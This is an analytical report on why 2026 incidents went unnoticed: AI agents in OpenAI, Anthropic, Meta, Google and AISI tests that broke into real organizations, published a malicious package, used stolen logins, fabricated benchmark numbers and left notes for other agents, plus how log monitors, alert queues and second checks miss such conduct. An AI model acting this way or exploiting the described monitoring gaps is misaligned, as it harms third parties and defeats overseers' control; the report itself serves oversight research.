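The warnings may have gone no further because of how OpenAI divided its work and sorted its incidents, or because people who understood them decided not to pass them on. Only the first would be structural secrecy, even if the people who stayed silent had respectable reasons.

Structural secrecy is a persuasive explanation of the wiki case in June and July, because the security team could have remained unaware without anyone hiding anything. Someone stopped a set of misbehaving agents and treated the matter as research. A letter from state attorneys general (2026) also quoted press reports that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

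The events of August are harder to explain this way. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the story appeared and had kept it secret while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. A spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison rightly called this denial quite narrow, since it doesn't address whether anyone else resisted or when officials knew. Nolan wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, but the Reuters story she cited contains no such claim, so that part of the critics' case needs better support.

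Willison also doubted that OpenAI would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was on public websites. But the posts had been public since 24 May and nobody outside had recognized them for three months, so an official would have had some reason to hope that they would stay unnoticed.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's own explanation suggests that it chose to wait 29 days. Kwon testified that the company had wanted to "understand more of the facts" before speaking to the affected organizations, and he conceded that it should have told them much sooner. OpenAI sent the email when no outsider knew of the breach and perhaps none ever would have, which is good evidence that it had not planned to hide the breach permanently. However, the email went out within a week of the Reuters story, when the company was under pressure to say what else its agents had done. A backlog may also have contributed to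 the delay, since OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations, but Kwon did not give that as a reason.

The choice of a public inbox looks like a result of how OpenAI was organized. The company had a team in Australia, and the Signals Directorate contacted that team on 16 September. The security staff in San Francisco seem to have followed the usual practice for reporting a software flaw without asking colleagues who would have known whom to call.

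The Australians also deliberately kept quiet about the breach for a while. On 18 September McDonald told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could no longer have helped another intruder use it. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

A meeting in early September is consistent with either reading. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified his government. If Altman knew about the portal, the silence extended to the top of the company. If he did not, he met Australia's deputy leader unaware that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, which his own security team had known for about three weeks. That would be a nearly pure case of structural secrecy. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei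 vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Altman later acknowledged to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, but an executive might say that in either case.

OpenAI could settle most of this from its own records, which could show who visited the wiki on 21 June, what they wrote down and who received it. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked when the company learned that its agents were using such sites, and when it reported the breaches to the safety committee that advises its board. The date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission would also help. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it before the Reuters story, someone there had judged the episode serious enough to tell a regulator, and "a research question" would no longer explain why the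 company had not told the wiki's owners.

The reply to Congress is another test, because OpenAI sent it at least 19 days after documenting the Medicare breach. Either the people who drafted the reply had seen that document and left the question about disclosure unanswered while knowing of a break-in at a foreign government's website, or they had not seen it and the company answered Congress without consulting its own review. The document could also be compared with the email of 10 September. Any facts that appear only in the email would support Kwon's explanation, and if there are none, OpenAI spent four weeks waiting for information it already had.

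## Breaches during security tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

AI laboratories often hire outside companies to test how well their models can hack, so the laboratory and the tester may each hold part of the record. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks for such tests. During tests on these networks, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the public internet and broke into real organizations. None of these companies has reported noticing at the time.

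### How Anthropic found the breaches

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the logs of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs the same day and halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had traced break-ins at three organizations to six runs. The earliest was in April, so the breaches had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organizations on 27 July, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

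The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took data from it. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's login details to get further into its systems. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

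People outside the tests had traces of this activity but did not raise the alarm. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, probably as routine malware. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic held the logs all along, and in the Opus 4.7 runs the agent had written that it was dealing with a real website and real users, so Anthropic could have read about the attack despite the boundary with Irregular. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admitted that its work on monitoring had missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it had run software over only a sample of the logs afterwards. It did not give the size of the sample, but a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had about an even chance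 of missing all six.

The division between the companies may have hidden the fact that the sandbox was open. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but it also wrote that neither company knew about the error. If Irregular's staff saw outgoing traffic, they might have assumed that Anthropic wanted it. Anthropic's staff, believing the network was closed, might have mistaken a real website for part of the test environment. This is conjecture, because neither company has disclosed what its staff saw. Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who also questioned OpenAI, asked Anthropic in August whether anyone at either company had noticed odd traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing any network logs. On 2 September he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question.

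### What the first search missed

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones, and it could not. In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant logs, and the agents had missed a set. Staff found the missing logs in August while collecting logs for a planned independent investigation by METR. These logs included a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in September, at least seven months later.

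The January log contained an unusually plain warning. The agent had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognized this and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's own testing software. After seven more failed attempts to quit, it eventually began exploring, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. An alert on the first failed attempt could have reached someone before the agent left the exercise. That person would only have needed to end a run that was already useless, without judging whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious.

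Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million logs. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation after a closer reading. In July it had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the agents had often written that they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had replayed the logs from chosen points, altering the evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when that evidence was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

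Opus 4.7, by contrast, acted against the real company's site in about 69 percent of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this rate (67 percent), but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator to zero. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

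Anyone who had opened these logs in the spring would have had only the agents' own explanations, and might have accepted them, as Anthropic at first did. But they could have seen that an agent was on the internet without deciding what it believed.

### One contractor and its competing customers

Anthropic's message to Irregular on 27 July led to further discoveries. Irregular warned OpenAI two days later, according to the account OpenAI published on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). An OpenAI model had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular has since confirmed that models from several customers attacked the same address. Irregular normally checks that its invented companies do not exist, but it missed this one.

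No laboratory could have seen from its own logs that competing companies' models were attacking the same outside company. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in that company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left, but Anthropic could not look up another laboratory's runs. Only Irregular, which supplied the environment to all the laboratories, could have noticed the pattern.

Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August, after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. One of Mann's sources said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the statement as very brief and vague. Meta does not appear to have said when the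 breach happened or who found it, so we can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. It told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026). Irregular told the BBC that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that others had already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*. Meta may therefore have learned of the breach from Irregular at about the same time as OpenAI did.

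Google took longer to disclose its breaches. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular, and Google confirmed this on a Friday in September, as Willison noted. That was about four months after the break-ins and more than five weeks after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. The date Google learned of them is not public.

Irregular's silence about Google is hard to interpret. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, Irregular wrote that it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but further down it wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Google had not yet confirmed anything. If Irregular knew about Gemini by then, it was keeping a customer's secret, and structural secrecy does not explain the delay. Otherwise, it had missed three break-ins in its own test environment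 during more than two weeks of investigation.

Irregular also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic had reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular did not say how many breaches there were, so outsiders cannot tell how many its staff overlooked.

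In its defence, Irregular says the logs are very hard to monitor. It typically runs at least thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and ordinary security tools flag most of the legitimate activity in a hacking test. These difficulties are a good reason not to rely on software that looks for suspicious behaviour, but a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, because any outside traffic should stand out in a test that is supposed to be sealed. But Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, so whoever watched the traffic would have needed a reliable list of which tests were sealed.

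### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had direct access to its records, with no contractor in between. In 122 runs starting on 25 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

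According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The traffic used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour. Staff then reviewed all the runs using software and expert readers. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

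Tor traffic would have been just as odd in a test of 100,000 runs, so the small number of runs had little to do with this discovery. Nobody was reading the logs when the alert came, and AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. An agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer, because AISI had allowed internet use and some of the 19 actions may have happened up to three days before the alert.

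AISI's test produced 122 logs, few enough for experts to review. Misbehaviour was also much more common at AISI, occurring in 8 percent of runs. A random sample of 10 logs would have had a 59 percent chance of including at least one of the 10 bad runs. Anthropic would have had to sample about 19,000 of its 141,006 logs for the same chance of including at least one of its six bad runs.

AISI's bigger advantage was that one organization had the network records, the agents' logs and the authority to stop the test. Its security staff could ask the colleagues running it. Anthropic finished identifying its three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. Anthropic had already halted its own tests, but Irregular may have kept running other laboratories' models in the same environment over the weekend. AISI was also slower when it had to deal with another organization, and did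 not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part until 3 August, six days after the alert.

| Tests | When the breach happened | When someone found it | When it became public | Who could see the agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Irregular, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic had the logs, and Irregular supplied the environment |
| Anthropic with Irregular, fourth incident | January | After staff found the missed logs in August | September | As above |
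| Meta with Irregular | Not public | Not public | 5 August | Irregular at least in part; Meta's access is not public |
| Google with Irregular | May | Not public | September | Irregular at least in part; Google's access is not public |
| AISI's own tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI, which had the logs and the network records |

### What a contract would have to settle

Anthropic and Irregular both explained the breaches, but neither described what their contract said about reading logs. The commitments laboratories and testers have made since then show what such a contract would need to cover.

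Someone reading the logs can't recognize a breach without knowing whether the sandbox is supposed to be sealed, so the log needs to include the test's intended setup. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's configuration with its customers. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every test and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. In Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 logs, the agent left the real company alone every time the operator told it to, which supports the second request.

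The contract would also have to say who reads the logs. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the agents' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor must be given the limits of the exercise, and it should alert a person and end any run that exceeds them. These are the most specific commitments any of the laboratories has published, but they don't specify whether the person alerted works for the laboratory or the tester, how quickly that person must respond, or who reads the logs that the monitor doesn't flag. Without a named recipient, the alerts could be ignored, as Knight Capital's 97 emails were.

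Reading the logs also takes time. Anthropic's seven breaching runs each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. On Irregular's usual schedule, testers would have 14 to 38 hours after a 34-hour run to check it, along with thousands of others, before the results were due. A laboratory that wants a tester to read the logs would have to allow a later deadline, pay for more staff or accept a smaller test.

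Each side would need access to the other's records. Irregular wants companies to share logs under "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time", but it has not published one. The terms might resemble those of an agreement that Anthropic signed with METR after the breaches, for an investigation. It lets METR, for an initial eight weeks, read logs from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. A laboratory and a tester could agree on similar access before a test starts and compare their records while it is running.

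Finally, the contract would have to say whom to warn and by when. On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside tests, including when to stop a run and how to report and escalate an incident. A tester with several customers also needs permission to warn all of them about a shared fault, even though they compete. Secrecy between customers did not stop Irregular from warning OpenAI within two days, but the public had to wait for each laboratory to disclose its own breaches. A fixed deadline, after which the tester could publish the number of breaches without naming its customers, would have let outsiders learn of Google's three before September.

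## Using AI models to read agent logs

No laboratory could hire enough people to read everything its agents write, so another AI model is now often the first to read a log. This makes unread logs harder to excuse, but people still have to read the alerts the model produces. Benchmark researchers have published the most detail on how well AI models read logs, though the logs they study matter less than those of agents doing real work.

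### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks for agents report only whether each attempt passed or failed, even when the software running them stores a full log, so an agent that solved the problem gets the same score as one that found the answer online.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers then searched 2,184 of the logs, about a tenth, with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find logs matching a written description of a behaviour. The model was GPT-5, which was also one of the nine being tested, so it read some of its own logs.

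The search found behavior that the scores didn't show. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research, some agents could not get the original code to run and typed in plausible numbers instead. On a web research benchmark, agents came across the correct answer to their task eight times, in a dataset on Hugging Face or in a published paper, though some recognized the answer and didn't use it. In a simulated airline's customer service, one agent refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent that overcharges a customer gets the same score of zero as one that gives up.

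These findings appeared nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face looking for test material. Anyone running a sealed test could have learned from the findings that agents look for answers on Hugging Face. Nobody could have predicted the attack from them, though, because the agents in the 2025 study had only looked at public pages.

Reading the logs also exposed a flaw in the airline test. The benchmark's official example agent came with sample conversations to imitate, and some of these were cases from the test. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before they discovered the leak through Docent's results, and they threw the scores out. The wrong refund and the overcharge both came from those runs, so they are examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

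To check Docent, people read 116 of the logs it had flagged and agreed with between 87 and 100 percent of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, which is much harder because it means reading long, unflagged logs.

Some of the same researchers later argued, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), that nobody should trust an agent's score without analyzing the logs. They went back to the airline test with 13 models. Each agent had to help a simulated customer by looking things up in a database and following a written policy. The score was the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that better agents failed more often, a sign that the answer key might be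 wrong. Language models then judged the logs without seeing the marks, and the researchers checked each question by hand.

They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The average was bound to rise somewhat, since the search had begun with tasks that agents failed. But the two averages imply that agents scored only 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks, about what one would expect if those tasks were close to impossible.

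Similar scores also hid a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

After finishing their work, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already reported many of the same faults in the airline test. They noted that such findings are scattered across papers, blog posts and social media, and proposed a public register of known problems for each benchmark. The scattering resembles structural secrecy, since separate groups each held part of the evidence, but it does not explain why so few people read benchmark logs. The researchers attribute this to the time and money that reading takes and the lack of accountability for skipping it.

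They also answered the objection that using a model to read logs recreates the original problem, because somebody must then check the model. They replied that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible for narrow questions but less so for open-ended reading. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach used roughly $300 of computing credits per log, and their analysis agents still made serious mistakes.

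An AI reader also needs information about what should have happened in a run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by Magda Dubois and colleagues, starts by defining the purpose of the analysis. In its worked example, the team read the logs of agents attempting 40 hacking exercises to check that the test had worked as intended. For this, the team needed to know the full setup, including what the agents could use and what information they had about the exercise.

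### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

Since about October 2025, OpenAI has used an AI model to read the logs of agents that write software for its employees. These agents can access some of the company's systems and inspect the documentation and code behind its safeguards. OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

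The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the whole session, including the employee's messages, the agent's chain of thought, and every tool call and its result. It assigned each session a category and a severity within 30 minutes of its end. Suspicious cases went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. People saw only the sessions that the monitor flagged, which OpenAI presented as a way to limit how much of its employees' work others read.

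In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by an agent. About 1,000 sessions reached moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. Assuming at least 20 million sessions in total, the monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one in 20,000. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or roughly two per eight-hour shift. Google's reliability teams aim to give an on-call engineer no more than two per shift.

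The low number may reflect how OpenAI graded severity as much as how its agents behaved. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a trade-news summary written with an AI assistant's help, reported that OpenAI called three kinds of misbehaviour common, by which it meant less than 1 percent of sessions: working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding doubts from the user. If one session in a thousand involved such behaviour, there would have been at least 20,000 cases, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. Neither Shapiro nor IT Brief UK gives a figure for cases below moderate severity, so outsiders can't tell how many of the monitor's findings went unread.

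OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, along with others that might have escaped notice. Matching the employees' reports is a low bar, because those are the problems a busy colleague would notice anyway. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in real work. The monitor caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to OpenAI's code, but the company said the test was easier than real life in several respects.

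Less than 0.1 percent of coding sessions fell outside the monitor's coverage, mostly because employees used unusual or local setups. But this figure is only for coding agents, and OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the breach that research runs had received less attention.

A separate OpenAI post, about safeguards for its Astra models, gives a different account. It describes the earlier monitoring as focused on "internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL training runs" (RL is reinforcement learning). The agents that first left notes on the package server in May were in training runs. If monitors were reading those runs, OpenAI should explain why the notes raised no alarm. Both accounts might be true if OpenAI monitored only its largest training runs and these were smaller, but it has not said so.

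### The rules OpenAI adopted after July

After the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, aiming to cover every run in which a model can use tools. According to its technical report, the system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts, such as those about violations of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company was also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

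The most important change is that OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause a run unless they can prove that the alert is false, whereas NASA's managers wanted proof that Columbia was in danger. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the run continue, but only if the alert had been serious enough to page anyone.

On 19 July, agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and forty minutes after the first alert, well before responders started stopping the runs. Under the time limits of 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to decide, the runs would have stopped an hour and forty minutes before the agents reached the secrets. But the new rule covers alerts from monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the alert on 19 July came from an ordinary security tool. For the limits to help in a similar case, OpenAI would have to apply them to both kinds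 of alert.

Both time limits start once a monitor has found something, and the rule doesn't limit how long the monitor may take to find it. Under the March arrangement, the monitor read a session after it ended. In runs as long as those in which Anthropic's agents broke into outside organizations, such a monitor could report a break-in many hours after it happened.

OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. No outside group appears to have verified this claim.

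Even if the claim is true, the warning might not have been early. The agents had been able to reach the outside internet for about 76 hours when they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems, so a page sent one day before that would have come two days after the sandbox failed. It would still have been in time to protect Hugging Face if staff had acted on it.

### A million runs a day

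A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the runs it reads that contain the behaviour it is looking for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Most people would consider this monitor very good.

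On an average day the monitor catches nine of the ten harmful runs. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 112 alerts is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a day's 1,009 or so alerts take 168 hours. Seven people would have to be checking alerts around the clock, which would require about 30 employees working 40-hour weeks.

The work would also be discouraging. Someone who checked 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift would find a real one about every second or third shift. The rest would be false alarms, which teach people to close alerts quickly. A rule to pause whenever staff are unsure would not last long either. If even one in ten alerts took more than half an hour to settle, the company would pause work about 100 times a day, almost always for no reason.

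Benchmark audits avoid this problem because they have few logs and look for common behaviour. On one of the web benchmarks, Docent flagged a broken instruction in 67 percent of failed runs. If half of all logs contain the behaviour, the hypothetical monitor's flags are right more than 99 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues advised researchers who look for rare, dangerous acts to concentrate on not missing any, since people can easily weed out false alarms by hand. That is good advice for a benchmark. Across the 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the monitor would raise about 22 false alarms, which would take less than four hours to check. With a million runs a day, the same approach would raise more false alarms than the staff could check.

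OpenAI's figures from March suggest that a monitor can raise far fewer alerts than the invented one. At one alert for every 20,000 sessions, a million runs would produce at most 50 alerts, about a day's work for one person. But a monitor can raise few alerts because it is accurate or because it misses everything except flagrant cases, and we would need its miss rate to tell which.

The miss rate is hard to measure. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful run a day among nearly a million unflagged runs. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A company can instead plant runs that it knows to be harmful and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted runs, its true catch rate for runs of that kind would probably lie between 83 and 94 percent. But planted runs resemble misbehaviour that people have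 already thought of. Before 2026, few people would have planted a run in which an agent left notes for other agents on a package server.

### What a second check gains and loses

A company could use another model to check each alert before a person sees it. Suppose this check keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. About 58 alerts would remain each day, and one in seven would be real. Reviewing them would take less than ten hours.

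The second check adds nearly one missed run a day, or around 330 a year. The company could catch most of these by making the first monitor more sensitive and using the second check to filter out the extra false alarms.

| Arrangement | Alerts for people each day | Real ones among them | Hours of checking | Harmful runs missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1,009 | 9 | 168 | 1 |
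| The same monitor with a second check | 58 | about 8 | 10 | about 2 |
| A more sensitive monitor (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) with a second check | 509 | about 9 | 85 | about 1 |

With the more sensitive monitor, the company would miss about as many harmful runs as it did with one monitor and no second check, but would do half the work. The arrangement in the middle row requires the least work but misses the most harmful runs, and a manager who saw only the length of the queue would probably choose it.

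The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Two models from the same developer may misjudge the same problems as harmless. If the second model could dismiss only half of the false alarms, people would still get about 500 alerts a day. The second model may also receive only the first model's summary of the log, in which case it can't detect anything the summary omits.

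A model that monitors a copy of itself might also make excuses for the copy or even cooperate with it. According to Shapiro, OpenAI planned to test whether its monitor could collude with the agents it watches. Nobody has reported such collusion, but the Hugging Face investigators suspected that their own analysis agents sympathized with the agents they were reading about, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

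The second check would also create a new set of unread records, because it would dismiss about 950 alerts a day, including an average of one about a harmful run. If the company doesn't record why the model dismissed each alert, or assigns no one to read those records, it would be hard to find out later that a warning about a harmful run had existed.

Some checks run before the agent acts, so they need no queue. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI reported that in preliminary experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. Catching most of them is less reassuring here than it would be for a list of alerts, because an agent that keeps trying for hours may need only one action to get through. Mistaken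 blocks also interrupt legitimate work.

### From unread logs to unread alerts

Splitting evidence between teams is one cause of structural secrecy, and an AI reader can overcome it where better-organized people might not. In the invented example of the wholesaler, the purchasing team and the security team each had half of the evidence that the agent had misused a colleague's login. The full log contained both halves, so a monitor reading it could have compared them within seconds. The logs of Anthropic's tests with Irregular likewise contained both the statement that the agents were offline and the tool calls that disproved it.

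However, a monitor that reads each log separately can miss patterns across logs. One agent's note on a shared server may look like a harmless oddity, and OpenAI learned that such communication was becoming more serious during training only when it went back over the logs and counted cases. Someone has to ask for these counts, because a queue of individually rated alerts does not provide them. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation include unauthorized coordination across runs, which suggests that it has recognized this problem.

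The monitor also reduces a session of several hundred steps to a category and a severity rating, perhaps with a short explanation. This summary may leave out the detail that matters, as NASA's one-page chart on the O-rings left out temperature. The severity rating also determines who hears about a session, just as a rating of "low" slowed the news of the Medicare breach within the Australian government. If the monitor rates a new kind of misbehaviour as mild, people may never see it, and the lack of objections could be mistaken for confirmation of the rating.

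Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on an AI monitor's alerts, as with Knight Capital's emails. Six weeks after the breach, OpenAI was still working out which teams must help respond to misalignment, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. By then it had been running monitors for most of a year and had dedicated teams to receive the alerts. Companies that buy their agents and have no such teams are unlikely to be better organized, though OpenAI is only one case.

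If managers know that staff can check 200 alerts a day and the monitor sends 1,009, they have decided to leave most of them unread for budget reasons, which is not structural secrecy. The problem is structural if the alerts go to people who lack the authority to stop a run or the knowledge to interpret them. An engineer who reads a clear alert and closes it because the last fifty were harmless is normalizing deviance. More staff would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the other two.

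These failures should be easier to detect than problems in unread logs. A company can record when each alert arrived, who opened it and what that person decided, and a thousand such entries a day are few enough to audit. It can also count the unopened alerts every morning, by date and severity, whereas nobody could have said in June 2026 how many of OpenAI's research logs contained something alarming.

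Investigators have found that agents falsified some of their own records, so a log is not always proof of what happened. A more general problem is that logs may omit part of an agent's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that saves computing power but does not put all of the model's reasoning into ordinary language. Safety researchers worry that this makes such models harder to supervise. The monitors that OpenAI expanded in August examine an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and in several of the 2026 incidents the agents had stated their plans openly in their reasoning. If less of that reasoning were written down, a monitor would have to rely more on tool calls and might not recognize a break-in until the agent had begun it.

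## Rules on keeping logs and reporting incidents

So far, lawmakers have mostly required companies to keep their agents' logs rather than read them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that collects suppliers' prices for a wholesaler would probably fall outside both categories, as would one taking a hacking test inside an AI laboratory.

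### Who keeps the logs and who looks at them

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so both can comply even if each holds only part of the evidence and they never compare logs.

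Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it are "enabled" to monitor its operation, notice anomalies and stop it. Because this duty covers only design, the provider can meet it even if nobody ever uses the stop button. Article 26 comes closer to requiring someone to read the logs. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

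None of the four articles explicitly requires anyone to read logs. A regulator could reasonably argue that a deployer who never opens a log is not monitoring, since Article 12 treats logs as a means of monitoring. But the provider writes the instructions for use, and a deployer whose instructions don't call for reading the logs regularly would have a fair defence.

EU law requires human checks in one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd, at least two competent people must verify the match separately, with exceptions for some policing and border work. The log must identify the people who checked. Lawmakers could not extend that rule to every run of a busy fleet of agents, but they could require a named person to receive a monitor's alerts and record a decision on each one. *EU AI Act deployer evidence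 gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes a similar point about the existing rule. Companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight, when the real evidence would be a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. Knight Capital had none of these for its 97 emails.

A complete log may also omit the facts that explain a failure. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, logs usually cover system events such as inputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. The wholesaler's log would show the agent signing in as a colleague, but not that the security team had never learned of the limit to public pages.

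The six-month minimum would have been too short for at least one of the 2026 incidents. In August, Anthropic's staff found the logs of the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6. A company that deleted logs after six months would have destroyed them by the end of July.

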